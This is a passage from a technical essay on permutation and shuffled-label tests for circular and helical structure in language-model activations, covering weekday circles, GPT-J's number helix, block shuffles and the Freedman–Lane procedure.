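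The true chance level for Mistral and Llama is probably below 0.83 because, according to Engels and colleagues, much of the linear structure in their plots comes from the duration. Anyone with the activations can check this by computing the five values of η. The plots are better evidence of calendar order than the probe's fit would be, because they show the top two principal components, which the researchers found without using the labels. The days form a circle in those components at many layers, though not all.

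The success of the edits also doesn't show that the days are arranged in calendar order. Suppose the seven days were equally far from each other, so their arrangement had no calendar order, and a researcher fitted the probe to a scrambled week. With six components, the fit would be perfect. If an activation were then edited to the scrambled circle's "Friday" point, its dot product with each day's true point would be proportional to the cosine of that day's angle from Friday on the scrambled circle. The cosine is largest for Friday, so the edited activation would still be closer to Friday than to any other day, and the edit might well change the answer. Real activations are not arranged like this, but the example shows the need for a missing baseline, the same edit with a probe fitted to a scrambled week.

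### Exchanging whole blocks

Brain-imaging statisticians have the same problem when a study scans each person several times. Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014), in *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, handle it by sorting the observations into blocks. If the observations in a block depend on each other in a pattern that repeats from block to block, the researcher may exchange whole blocks, provided the blocks are the same size and list their observations in the same order. If all observations within a block are related in the same way, the researcher may shuffle inside the block instead.

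For the weekday prompts, each day is a block of seven activations, ordered by duration. Exchanging whole blocks is the same as the label-level shuffle. Monday's three-day prompt can only trade places with another day's three-day prompt, so the shuffle preserves the effect of duration. B blocks allow at most B! rearrangements, or 5,040 for seven days.

Filtering the prompts can easily break the equal-size condition. A researcher might reasonably keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly, since the circle presumably matters most for those. For Mistral, that would leave three prompts for Wednesday and six for Saturday, so the blocks would no longer be interchangeable.

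Shuffling the day names separately within each duration tests for any information about the day, just as shuffling all 49 rows does, because it can give Monday's two-day prompt and Monday's three-day prompt different names. This is true even though it keeps the durations balanced and allows (7!)⁷ rearrangements, about 8 × 10²⁵, instead of 5,040.

Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-level block permutation*, extended the method to blocks within blocks and measured the effect of ignoring them. They simulated families of siblings and tested whether a measurement was related to a predictor. Shuffling everyone freely kept the false-positive rate at the intended 5 per cent if either the measurement or the predictor was independent between relatives. When relatives resembled each other in both, free shuffling produced too many false positives, but shuffling that preserved the family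 structure did not. Weekday prompts in the same block resemble each other in both to an extreme degree, because all seven have the same label and contain the same day word.

They also gave an example with real data from about 500 people in the Human Connectome Project, a brain-imaging study that recruited many twins and siblings. With free shuffling, the thickness or area of four small regions of the cortex seemed related to height, weight or body mass index. None of the four remained significant when the shuffles preserved the family structure.

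Restricting the shuffles reduces statistical power. In their simulations, the loss was slight but consistent when the data were independent and free shuffling would have been valid. The loss is more noticeable with seven labels, because the p-value cannot fall below 1/360.

### What more prompts can do

Averaging over more prompts per day reduces noise without adding labels. If the activations for one day have variance σ² around their mean, the average of m independent prompts has variance σ²/m, so noise is less likely to hide a real calendar order.

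For an encoding fit, which predicts activations from labels, the researcher can average the activations for each day before running the test without changing the p-value. Every day occurs once with every duration, so the total variance splits into a part between the day averages and a part within days. The circle can only explain variance between the averages, so the R² on 49 rows equals the R² on the seven averages multiplied by the share of variance that lies between days. A label-level shuffle doesn't change that share, so both versions give the same p-value. For a decoding fit, the two p-values can differ because the within-day variation affects the probe's coefficients.

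A row-level shuffle, by contrast, treats seven prompts about Monday as seven independent pieces of evidence about where Monday lies, so repeated prompts can shrink the p-value and make the evidence seem stronger than it is. There are about 7 × 10³⁶ distinct ways to distribute seven copies of each day name over 49 rows, and every additional prompt increases the number. In practice, only the number of shuffles the researcher runs limits how small the p-value can be.

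The error bars in the editing experiment have the same issue. Engels and colleagues divide the standard deviation of the 294 weekday scores by the square root of 294, and they attribute the narrower error bars for months to the larger number of scores, 1,584. But the 294 scores come from only 42 ordered pairs of days, each repeated with seven durations. If the effect depends mostly on the pair of days, the weekday error bars are too narrow.

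### Testing for the answer day

In the crossed design, each answer day occurs exactly once with every starting day and once with every duration. A researcher can therefore remove the effects of starting day and duration and keep the effect of the answer intact, which a simple list of weekday sentences wouldn't allow.

Engels and colleagues examined Mistral's activations at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The leading principal components showed no obvious circle. They regressed the layer 25 activations on indicators for each starting day and each duration, subtracted the prediction, and found a clear circle of answer days in the residuals.

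They used similar regressions to test which attention heads, the parts of the model that move information between positions, already contain the answer. They fitted each head's output first with indicators for the starting day and duration, then with indicators for the answer day as well, and compared the two R² values. Adding terms to a regression never lowers R², so a label-level shuffle is needed to estimate how much it would rise by chance. The researcher shuffles the seven starting days and the seven durations separately, computes the answer day from the shuffled values, and refits.

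Averaged over all pairs of shuffles, the answer day explains by chance exactly one sixth of the variance left after accounting for the starting day and duration. The 49 rows have 6 × 6 = 36 dimensions left, and the answer day occupies six of them, which the shuffles on average spread evenly over the 36. For months, the fraction is 11/121, or one eleventh.

| Attention head, weekday task | R² without the answer | R² expected by chance with it | Reported R² with it |
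|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 21, head 26 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Layer 28, head 18 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

Chance accounts for nearly all of the 0.10 rise at layer 21, but the rise at layer 28 is far larger than chance would produce. Both results are consistent with Engels and colleagues' conclusion from the raw figures that heads before layer 25 take no part in computing the answer.

This test is less limited than a test of the weekday circle because it shuffles two sets of seven labels. There are 5,040² pairs of shuffles, and every 294 of them sort the prompts into the same seven answer groups, which leaves 86,400 distinct results. The smallest attainable p-value for the claim that the head's output depends on the answer day is therefore 1/86,400. The claim that the answer days lie in calendar order again involves only seven labels, which have 360 distinct orders.

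### Held-out prompts and held-out days

Researchers often guard against overfitting by scoring a probe on held-out data. When several prompts share the same weekday label, the score depends on whether the researchers held out individual prompts or whole days.

If a researcher holds out ten of the 49 prompts at random, the chance that any day loses all seven of its prompts is about one in 100,000, so the training set almost certainly includes every day. A high score on the held-out prompts shows that the fit isn't tied to particular prompts. It is little evidence about calendar order, because a probe trained with the days in a scrambled order would also place new Monday prompts wherever it had learned to place Monday.

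Holding out a day, as in leave-one-out testing, means removing all seven of its prompts. This tests the arrangement, but five components are too many for this test because, with an intercept, they give the probe six coefficients for each coordinate. If the components vary only with the day, the probe can fit the six training days exactly in any order, and any noise in the components passes directly into its prediction for the seventh. The months are safer because holding one out leaves eleven training labels for the same six coefficients.

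Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, combine held-out data with a shuffled-label test. They gave language models sequences from hidden Markov models, which are random processes where an unobserved state produces each visible symbol. Their probe predicts the belief, meaning the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states. For each process they generated 4,096 sequences and held out a fifth. They point out that a high score on the held-out sequences doesn't by itself rule out a linear map flexible enough to fit any target. So they also permuted the beliefs across training examples, refitted the probe with the same settings, and scored it on test data with the correct beliefs.

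This is a row-level shuffle, and its null hypothesis is that the activations contain no linear information about the belief. Shuffling rows is appropriate here because the belief is continuous and takes many values, and because activations from the same position in different sequences are independent draws. The repeated-label problem returns only in very short sequences. With three possible symbols there are only 81 sequences of length four, so most of the held-out sequences must duplicate ones in the training set.

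Shuffling the seven day names in the training data while keeping the correct names in the test data gives a misleading result when the question is whether the activations follow calendar order. If the probe uses six components that vary only with the day, it fits any scrambled week perfectly and then places every test prompt at its scrambled position. Scored against the correct names, the true order has an R² of 1, no other order matches it, and the average over all orders is −1. The p-value would therefore be 1/5,040 for almost any seven points, whether or not their arrangement reflects the calendar. Testing the order requires applying the same permutation of day names to the training and test prompts.

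## The number helix in GPT-J: fitting a randomized order

Integers suit a shuffled-label test much better than weekdays do. A hundred integers can be ordered in about 10¹⁵⁸ ways, and a helix fitted to a random order explains little of the variance. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran this kind of control on GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. They scored the scrambled helix by its effect on the model's answers instead of by R², and the two measures can give different results.

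### The fit and the patch

The prompts are additions such as "Output ONLY a number. 37+52=", with both numbers between 0 and 99. GPT-J answers 80.5 per cent of the 10,000 prompts correctly. At each layer, the researchers fitted the helix to the activations at the first number. A token's activation in GPT-J depends only on the text up to that token, which here does not include the second number. Each layer therefore has exactly one distinct activation per integer, so repeated prompts need no special handling. A hundred centred points span at most 99 dimensions, so reducing them to 100 principal components loses nothing.

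The shape came from looking at the integers from 0 to 360. A Fourier decomposition, which splits the activations into waves of different periods, gave strong components at periods 2, 5 and 10. The first principal component rose almost in a straight line from 0 to 99 and jumped at 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a period of 100 because that component was large and because people write numbers in base ten. (They chose the periods by looking at the activations, which complicates any later test.)

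They patched the helix into the model to find out whether the model uses it. Each test needs two prompts that differ only in the first number, such as 37+52 and 14+52.

1. Run the model on 14+52 and record the logit of 89, which is the answer to the other prompt.
2. Compute the helix's point for 37 and convert it back into a full activation.
3. Run 14+52 again, putting that activation in place of the one at "14" in a single layer.
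4. Record how much the logit of 89 has risen.

The score at each layer is the average rise over 100 pairs of prompts. The table gives each patch's score at its best layer. The last column is the chance level p/(n − 1) with n = 100. Here p excludes the sine with period 2, because it is zero at every integer.

| What goes into the model | Rise in the correct logit | Share of the full effect | Mean R² with shuffled labels |
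|---|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 8.34 | 100% | – |
| Helix, periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 | 7.21 | 86% | 8/99 = 0.08 |
| The same circles without the line | 6.83 | 82% | 7/99 = 0.07 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 | 74% | – |
| Ninth-degree polynomial | 3.09 | 37% | 9/99 = 0.09 |

The polynomial is a useful comparison because it uses the integers in their true order and has about as many terms as the helix. A ninth-degree polynomial can turn at most eight times, so it can follow one slow wave between 0 and 99 but not ten waves of period 10. Its score of 3.09 roughly measures how much a smooth representation of a number's size helps the model. Most of the helix's advantage must come from the shorter periods.

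### A helix through scrambled numbers

A flexible enough formula would fit the integers in any order. To test whether the helix was that flexible, Kantamneni and Tegmark randomized the order of the integers, refitted the helix and patched it in again. They found that the refitted helix was "not causally relevant" and concluded that the helix form is not too expressive. They don't report a p-value or how many randomized orders they tried.

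The algebra behind the chance level explains why the scrambled helix failed. Averaged over all orders, the fitted vector for an integer is the mean activation plus 8/99 of that integer's own deviation from the mean. Any particular order also adds a random mixture of the other integers' activations. Patching in a scrambled helix is therefore much like patching in the mean activation with about 8 per cent of the correct one mixed in. A formula with 99 independent functions of the label would reproduce every activation exactly in any order, so its scrambled version would score the full 8.34.

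The control supports the paper's conclusion about expressiveness, but it is easy to pass. The polynomial describes the numbers much less well than the helix, yet it has a slightly higher chance level and would almost certainly also fit the true order better than a scrambled one. The control shows that the order matters, but the evidence for circles comes from comparing the helix with the polynomial.

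A low R² can also be well above chance here. By Bavaud's variance formula for random rotations, the standard deviation of the shuffled R² is at most about 0.04, a maximum it reaches when all the points lie along a single line. An R² of 0.25 would therefore be more than four standard deviations above chance, although the same R² for a weekday circle would be below its chance level of 0.33.

There are so many possible orders that, in practice, the smallest attainable p-value depends only on how many shuffles the researcher runs. The hundred integers are still not independent pieces of evidence, because some share digits, for example 37 and 47.

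If Kantamneni and Tegmark tried only one random order, the formula (1 + b)/(1 + B) could not give a p-value below 1/2. Patching the same scrambled order at all 28 layers wouldn't help, because the layers are not independent. A single shuffle can still be informative when the spread of chance scores is known in advance, which it isn't for a patching effect. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) trained probes to identify the integers from 0 to 999 from their embeddings, the vectors a model stores for its tokens. They tested each probe in 20 rounds on integers left out of its training. Their best probe, built from sine waves, was nearly perfect on most models, and the probes' accuracy was 0 when the embeddings were randomly permuted. Guessing would identify only about one integer in a thousand, so near-perfect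 accuracy is far beyond chance even without more permutations.

### R² and patching measure different things

R² weights every direction by its variance, whether or not later layers use it, while the patching score depends only on how the replacement changes the output. A shuffled-label test of R² can therefore detect an arrangement that later layers don't use, and a test of patching can detect one that accounts for little of the variance.

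At every layer, the first nine principal components explain at least as much variance as the helix, because no other nine-dimensional approximation has a smaller squared error. But in the table, the helix raises the correct logit by 7.21, while the components raise it by only 6.13. Some of the components' nine dimensions capture variation that matters little for addition.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also tried to add numbers along a straight line. They fitted a line to the first 50 principal components of the activations for 0 to 99 and got an R² of 0.997. This must be a decoding fit, since a line that explained 99.7 per cent of the activations' variance would leave almost none for circles to explain. Such a fit would average 50/99, or 0.51, by chance, so 0.997 is still impressive. But when they added numbers by adding their positions on the line, they got fewer than 20 per cent of sums below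 100 right, whereas GPT-J gets more than 80 per cent of them right.

A rough calculation gives the same result. The integers from 0 to 99 have a standard deviation of 28.9, so an R² of 0.997 leaves a typical error of 1.6, and the sum of two such positions is typically off by 2.2. If the errors follow a bell curve, the sum is within half a unit of the right answer about 18 per cent of the time, so a fit with an almost perfect R² can still be too imprecise for the task.

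Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found a similar gap between networks. They trained several network designs, each with about 300 million parameters, on the same text and looked for periodic structure in the embeddings of the integers 0 to 999. When a period divides the number of integers, the R² of its circle fit equals the share of the Fourier power at that period, so a tall enough spike means the circle fit beats chance. All the networks had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. They then trained a linear classifier to read the last digit from the embeddings, with scores scaled so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The classifier scored 85 on a transformer, the design GPT-J uses, but only at chance on an LSTM, an older recurrent design, even though the LSTM had more power at period 10 and its harmonics.

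The spike depends on how far apart the averages for the ten last digits are, but the classifier also requires numbers that share a last digit to stay close together, and in the LSTM they scatter too widely. Fu and colleagues prove that periodic power is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of classification. A shuffled-label test of R² cannot distinguish the two networks if both have a circle that beats chance.

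Patching a subspace can change the output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, according to work cited in the position paper *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). Shuffling the labels does not rule this out, because a helix in the true order could act through such a pathway while a scrambled one does not. The paper also collects cases where standard methods produced plausible explanations of random networks. It recommends several comparisons besides shuffled labels, including running the same analysis on a network with randomized weights, which tests whether training produced the structure rather than whether the structure follows the labels.

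### Building the null distribution of patching effects

A full test of the patching score would go as follows.

1. Fix the 100 pairs of prompts. Store the clean activations and the unpatched logits, which no shuffle changes.
2. Permute the hundred integers and refit the helix at every layer.
3. Compute the fitted vector for each integer under the same permutation, patch it in, and measure the rise in the logit of the true answer.
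4. Average over the pairs at each layer and keep the highest average.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and count how often a scrambled helix does at least as well as the true one.

In step 3, a researcher could instead fit the helix to the scrambled integers and then look up its points by the true integers. Kantamneni and Tegmark's description, that they randomized the integers "while fitting the helix", is compatible with either procedure. The choice can determine the result for weekdays, but it should matter little here because a scrambled fit retains only about 8 per cent of an integer's own activation.

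The scrambled scores may not centre on zero. Replacing "14" with something close to the average number removes the evidence for 66, the answer to 14+52, and that alone may raise or lower the logit of 89. Patching in the average activation would therefore be a useful extra baseline, and it takes only one round of runs.

Step 4 keeps the best layer because the scores in the table are also the best over layers. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) correctly handles a similar search over the features of a sparse autoencoder. It finds the largest difference in mean activation between two groups across all features, and compares it with the largest difference across all features in each of 200 permutations. The observed maximum was 31.55. The permuted maxima averaged 1.43, and none reached the observed value. Comparing the observed maximum with permuted scores for a single feature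 would have exaggerated the evidence.

The full test takes a moderate amount of computation. GPT-J has 28 layers, so each scrambled order needs 28 × 100 = 2,800 patched runs, and 999 orders need about 2.8 million. At two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, a run on a ten-token prompt takes roughly 1.2 × 10¹¹ operations. The total is about 3.4 × 10¹⁷, or some three hours on a graphics card that sustains 30 trillion operations per second. Refitting the helices adds almost nothing. Kantamneni and Tegmark estimate that all the experiments in their paper take two days on one such card, so they could feasibly have run the full test.

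Fitting 20 scrambled orders would take about four minutes. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) also uses only 20 shuffles in a different setting, where it repeats probes for word categories at 32 stages of a small model's training. With 20 shuffles, the smallest attainable p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so the result is significant at 0.05 only if the true labels fit better than every shuffle. Twenty shuffles would be enough for a single planned test of the helix, but not for a separate test at each layer.

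### Integers left out of the fit

Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted the helix to 80 per cent of the integers and patched in its predictions for the other 20 per cent. The helix and the circles again did better than the principal components. Because every integer has only one activation, this split holds out whole labels, unlike a random split of the weekday prompts.

The held-out test removes the small share of each fitted vector that comes from the integer's own activation. The held-out helix vector for 37 is computed from only the number 37 and a formula fitted to other integers, yet patching it in has a larger effect than patching in the principal components, which are computed from the model's actual activation for 37.

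A helix fitted to integers in scrambled order could not usefully predict the activation for an integer left out of the fit, so the held-out test and the shuffle both check that the order carries information. Only the held-out test checks that the formula predicts new points well enough for the model to use them. That test is limited because the training set contains integers similar to the held-out ones. If the split was random, every last digit almost certainly remained in training, so the test provides little evidence about whether the ten digits lie on a smooth circle or in ten separately learned positions.

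In another check, the researchers left out all the numbers ending in 3, but this doesn't settle that question because they fitted only the line and the circle of period 100. They then projected the activations for 3, 13 and so on up to 93 into the space of the fitted helix, and each landed roughly where it should. For example, 93 fell between 89 and 95. They took this as evidence of a continuous curve, in the sense that the model has sensible positions between the points used in the fit.

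This check runs in the decoding direction and has no numerical score. It shows that numbers ending in 3 follow the slow trend set by the rest, which a scrambled order would not reproduce. A gently bending line would also pass, since a circle of period 100 changes little from one integer to the next. The check would be harder to pass with periods 2, 5 and 10 included, because the fit would have to place the last digit 3 using only the other nine digits. Those nine are enough to determine the five terms for these periods and a constant.

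### Where the helix falls short

Addition was one of six tasks. In the other five, GPT-J had to subtract 23 from a number, divide a number by 5 and drop the remainder, multiply an even number by 1.5, find a number's remainder after division by 2, or solve x − a = 0. Patching in the helix had an effect on all of them, but patching in nine principal components had a larger effect on the division, multiplication and equation tasks. Kantamneni and Tegmark concede that the model's representations of numbers may have structure that the helix misses.

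A shuffled-order test would probably not have revealed this, because a scrambled helix carries so little information that the true one should outperform it on every task. The principal components are a stricter comparison. They always retain at least as much variance as the helix, so we should expect them to do better on some tasks, but the tasks where they don't do better need explaining.

For addition, the researchers also removed the helix's directions from the activations and found that this hurt performance about as much as removing the whole activation. A scrambled helix would be a more informative control here than it was for patching. Its directions are also mixtures of number activations, so removing them might hurt performance considerably too.

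In another model, OLMo 2 32B, Kadlčík and colleagues found little of the usual wave pattern in the number embeddings, and their sine-wave probe did poorly. The model still got only 0.05 per cent of sums wrong when adding two numbers below 500.

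## Digits, token frequency and shuffles restricted to groups

Kantamneni and Tegmark randomized the order of the integers in their GPT-J test with a free shuffle, in which any of the hundred integers could take any other's place. This breaks every link between a number and its activation, including links that don't involve a circle. If the true order fits better than the shuffled ones, the model may place integers on a circle, or it may only separate short numbers from long ones or common numbers from rare ones.

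### Why integers are not interchangeable

GPT-J's first principal component jumps at 100, which clearly shows the problem. Kantamneni and Tegmark took this to mean that the model represents three-digit integers differently. They fitted the helix only to 0–99, which avoids the jump but still mixes ten one-digit numbers with ninety two-digit numbers.

Digit count alone can make a circle fit look significant when the activations contain no circle. Suppose a model gave all the one-digit numbers one activation and all the two-digit numbers another. A circle with period 100, fitted to the numbers from 0 to 99, would explain 22 per cent of the variance, against 2 per cent by chance, because the ten one-digit numbers are neighbours on that circle. No reordering of the labels would fit better, since ten consecutive numbers are already as close together as ten labels can be. A free shuffle would therefore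 give about the smallest p-value that the number of shuffles allows. Over the integers from 0 to 359, if the activations changed only at 100, a circle of period 360 would have an R² of 0.59.

A number's frequency in text is harder to deal with because it varies with the last digit as well as with size. For example, people write 50 more often than 47. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2025) cites earlier work in which GPT-J's accuracy at arithmetic rose with the frequency of the numbers in its training data.

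Numbers also differ in how they are tokenized. GPT-J has a single token for each integer up to 361, Pythia-6.9B for each up to 557 and Llama 3.1 8B for each up to 999. Larger numbers split into pieces, and an activation at the last piece isn't comparable with one for a whole number. GPT-2 has single tokens for only 819 of the integers below 1,000, according to Fu and colleagues. Tokenizers of this kind build tokens from common strings, so a researcher who keeps only single-token integers is also selecting by frequency.

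### Permuting the unit digits

To test for a circle of period 10, a researcher can shuffle only the unit digits of the integers from 0 to 99. Each integer is 10t + u, where t is the tens digit and u the unit digit. The researcher draws one permutation of the ten unit digits, applies it to u in every decade, and then refits the circle. For example, if the permutation turns 3 into 8, then 13 becomes 18 and 93 becomes 98.

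In Winkler and colleagues' terms, the ten integers that share a unit digit form a block, and the shuffle exchanges whole blocks. This preserves differences between decades, including the one between one-digit and two-digit numbers. As with the weekday prompts, a separate permutation in each decade would test for any information about the unit digit, not for the order of the digits.

Ten labels have 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, which fall into groups of 20 that give the same test statistic. That leaves 181,440 distinct orders, so the smallest attainable p-value is 1/181,440, or about 0.0000055. Using the integers from 0 to 999 would not lower this minimum.

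As with the weekday prompts, the circle can explain only the variance between the label averages. Here the labels are the ten unit digits, so a fit with p terms explains on average p/(n − 1) of that variance by chance, with n = 10. A circle of period 10 has two terms, so its chance level is 2/9. Fitting periods 2, 5 and 10 together takes five terms, because period 2 contributes only a cosine, and raises the chance level to 5/9.

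Fu and colleagues prove a lemma that gives the same count. The variance between the unit-digit averages equals the total Fourier power at nine frequencies, from 1/10 to 9/10 of a cycle per integer. Period 10 covers two of them (1/10 and 9/10), period 5 two more, and period 2 one. On average, a random order spreads the variance evenly over all nine.

Under a free shuffle of the same hundred integers, the fit with the three periods has an average R² of 5/99, or 0.05. If differences between unit digits accounted for 30 per cent of the variance, but the digits were arranged in no order, the fit would average 0.3 × 5/9 = 0.17. That is more than three times the free-shuffle average, so a researcher who used the free shuffle would probably report a circle.

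The following calculations compare the two shuffles on four artificial arrangements, using a circle of period 10 alone.

| Where the integers from 0 to 99 lie | R² | p, free shuffle | p, unit digits shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiples of ten at one point, all others at another | 0.22 | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | 1 |
| Ten points, one per unit digit, all equally far apart | 0.22 | about 10⁻⁸⁶ | 1 |
| Ten points, one per unit digit, in order on a regular ring | 1.00 | about 10⁻⁹¹ | 1/181,440 |
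| Evenly spaced along a straight line | 0.006 | about 0.7 | about 0.03 |

In the first two rows, the free shuffle gives very strong evidence for a circle, although neither row contains one. The pattern in the first row could easily arise from token frequency, if a model separated round numbers from the others because they are common. Shuffling the unit digits gives no evidence for a circle in either row, because every order of the digits scores exactly 2/9.

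For the straight line, by contrast, the restricted shuffle can falsely indicate a circle. Only 1 per cent of the line's variance lies between unit digits, but the unit-digit averages rise evenly from 0 to 9, and a circle fit captures 63 per cent of this between-digit variance. About 3 per cent of random orders would fit a circle as well. (This figure treats shuffles as random rotations, which is accurate enough here.)

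A low p-value can also come from a different periodic pattern than the one of interest. If a model only distinguished even numbers from odd ones, a fit with periods 2, 5 and 10 would have an R² of 1 between unit digits. Only one random order in 126 keeps the even digits in alternating positions, so p would be 0.008 even though the ten digits didn't form a ring. Testing period 10 on its own avoids this, because a pure even–odd difference contributes nothing to it.

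### The Freedman–Lane procedure

When a shuffle can't hold a rival explanation fixed, the researcher can include it in the regression as what statisticians call a nuisance variable. The number line is one example. Frequency is another, since hardly any two integers have exactly the same frequency and so could be swapped. David Freedman and David Lane published a method in 1983 that works as follows for a circle of period 10.

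1. Regress the activations on the nuisance variables alone, such as the integer itself, its digit count and the logarithm of its frequency. Keep the fitted values and the residuals.
2. Add the cosine and sine to the regression. Record the share of the residual variance that they explain.
3. Permute the residuals among the integers, moving each integer's whole vector at once.
4. Add the fitted values from step 1 back in their original places. In the resulting artificial data, the nuisance variables keep their estimated effect and the circle has none.
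5. Run both regressions again on the artificial data and record the new score.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 and compute the p-value from the count, as in any shuffled-label test.

Step 5 has to include the nuisance variables because permuted residuals correlate with them by chance. Adding the fitted values back doesn't change the score in step 2, since the new regressions remove them again, but it does change a score that divides by the total variance.

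The procedure assumes that the errors, the part of the data that the nuisance variables don't explain, are exchangeable under the null hypothesis. Winkler and colleagues point out that the test would be exact if the researcher knew the true nuisance coefficients. In practice the researcher has to estimate them, which makes the residuals depend on one another, so the test is approximate. *Permutation inference for canonical correlation analysis* also describes permutation tests with nuisance variables as approximate. *Permutation tests for experimental data* calls simple reordering "generally indefensible" when nuisance variables matter, but adds that no permutation method for this problem is generally accepted.

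The regression can also leave part of frequency's effect in the residuals if that effect is curved and the researcher fits a straight line. Because frequency rises and falls with the last digit, what remains can look like a circle.

*Permutation inference for canonical correlation analysis* warns against regressing the nuisance variables out of both the activations and the cosine and sine, and then shuffling the residuals without fitting the nuisance variables again. The error is largest when there are few labels. With ten unit-digit averages and three nuisance variables, the residuals have only six dimensions left, so the unshuffled score averages 2/6, or 0.33, under the null hypothesis. Shuffling spreads the residuals over all nine dimensions again, so the shuffled scores average 2/9, or 0.22, and the test finds too many circles. With a hundred separate integers, the two averages would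 be 2/96 and 2/99, and the error would hardly matter.

Guan (2026), in *Latent States in Neural Networks*, applied the Freedman–Lane procedure to neural networks. Guan trained separate classifiers on successive periods of Reddit posts and Yelp reviews, and sorted the periods into states using only the classifiers' weights. Guan then tested whether a classifier does better on another period from its own state than on one from a different state. Two nuisance variables, the difference in class mix between the periods and the time separating them, could explain such an advantage. Guan permuted the residuals 10,000 times, exchanging them only between pairs of periods equally far apart.

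On the Reddit data, sharing a state raised the classifier's score by 0.0375 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p < 0.0001). On the Yelp data the coefficient was −0.0003, yet the one-sided p-value was 0.0234, because the shuffled coefficients were centred further below zero. This shift must come from restricting the shuffle. Exchanging residuals only between pairs with equal time gaps preserves any effect of time that a straight line misses. Guan attributes the shift to overlap between the states and the nuisance variables, but overlap alone can't cause it, because freely permuted residuals average to zero for every pair and so give an average coefficient of zero. The restriction makes the comparison fairer, and the shift shows why a coefficient should be compared with its own null distribution instead of with zero.

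The Yelp result is still weak. Its 3,080 ordered pairs come from only 56 periods, and pairs that share a period are not independent, so the true p-value may well be higher than 0.0234.

### Other causes of periods 2, 5 and 10

Adjusting for frequency does not show whether any set of tokens would have similar structure. Štefánik and colleagues compared number tokens with 1,000 random word pieces found in the vocabularies of all the models they studied. They used the input embeddings of eight OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 models. For each pair of models, they measured how well the similarities between tokens in one model matched those in the other. The match was better for numbers than for random word pieces in every pair.

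They also ranked the Fourier frequencies in each model's embeddings by strength and measured how much the top 63 overlapped between models. The overlap was perfect for numbers in every pair of models and lower for random pieces. The perfect score is partly due to the choice of cutoff, since 63 was the largest number of frequencies at which all the models matched. Beyond about 250 frequencies, the overlap was higher for random pieces than for numbers.

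Random pieces also favoured a few Fourier frequencies. The researchers suspect this comes from the sampling, because only common pieces appear in every vocabulary. Word pieces have no numerical order, so their Fourier spectrum also depends on the order in which the researcher lists them. The comparison is good evidence that models agree more on numbers than on ordinary tokens. It doesn't separate the effect of numerical value from that of token frequency, which would require word pieces matched to the integers by token frequency.

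Fu and colleagues tested the effect of token frequency directly by changing their transformer's training text, which was 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. In one version, they replaced every number with a randomly drawn one, preserving only how often each number occurs. The spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 remained, but the accuracy of the linear classifier that reads the last digit fell to chance.

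They found spikes at the same three periods even without a network, in a list of how often each integer occurs in the text. A free-shuffle test could therefore give a "significant" circle of period 10 for a table of word counts.

The table gives the classifier's score for the last digit, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. All the networks had the spikes.

| Network | Change to the training text | Last-digit score |
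|---|---|---|
| Transformer | None | 85.4 |
| Transformer | At most eight numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| Transformer | Only one number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Transformer | Only two tokens visible at a time | 40.6 |
| Transformer | Runs of numbers swapped in from other documents | 28.8 |
| Transformer | Each number drawn at random by frequency | Chance |
| Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent design | None | 77.8 |
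| word2vec, an older method for word vectors | None | 29.3 |
| LSTM | None | Chance |
| LSTM with shortcuts around its layers | None | 39 |

The scores fall gradually as the text loses information about which words and numbers occur together, while the spikes hardly change. Frequency is therefore enough to produce the spikes, but not embeddings from which a classifier can decode the last digit.

Token frequency is unlikely to be the full explanation in widely used models, since the last-digit score was at least 99.4 in eight of them, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3. But a high score doesn't establish a circle, because a classifier with ten classes would do just as well if the unit digits had unrelated directions, as in the second row of the table of artificial arrangements. The classifier measures how cleanly the digits separate, whereas the unit-digit shuffle tests their order.

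Levy and Geva used other number bases, rather than shuffles, as a baseline. They trained circular probes on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to read every digit of the numbers up to 2,000, and repeated this with the same numbers written in other bases. On 200 held-out numbers, the probes got all the digits right 91 and 92 per cent of the time in base 10, respectively. Base 5 was next, at 67 and 72 per cent, and no other base exceeded 16 per cent.

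Some of these comparisons are uneven because small bases need more digits. If errors were independent, a probe that read each binary digit correctly 85 per cent of the time would get all eleven right only 17 per cent of the time. Bases 7, 8, 9, 11 and 12 need four digits, like base 10, but scored between 4 and 12 per cent, so the advantage of base 10 is real. But changing the base doesn't test the order of the ten digits. If each digit had its own direction, a probe trained on scrambled digits could do equally well.

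Tokenization can also determine whether periodic structure forms. Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on addition. With numbers of up to nine digits, which the tokenizer splits into groups of three, the networks developed spectral spikes at the expected periods, and the last digit could be read out almost perfectly. With numbers small enough to be single tokens, the spectrum varied with the random seed and training method, and readout stayed near chance. They attribute the difference to the fact that each group of three digits in a long sum is a remainder after division by 1,000, which makes the task periodic, whereas single-token sums impose no such pattern. When they wrote the sums in base 15, remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 could be read from the networks instead.

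### One result under several null models

A study of gene representations shows how much the choice of null model can matter. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (Kendiukhov, 2026) examined scGPT, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells, which assigns each gene a vector at every layer. An automated system based on a language model proposed 141 hypotheses about how these vectors are arranged and tested them against increasingly strict null models.

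| Null model | What the comparison keeps |
|---|---|
| Shuffle each coordinate separately across genes | The values in each coordinate |
| Shuffle which gene pairs count as regulatory | The vectors and the number of such pairs |
| Rewire the graph of nearest neighbours | How many neighbours each gene has |
| Shuffle pairs within matched groups | How strongly paired genes are active together, and their numbers of neighbours |
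| Compare with the toughest threshold of all | Whatever the most demanding null model keeps |

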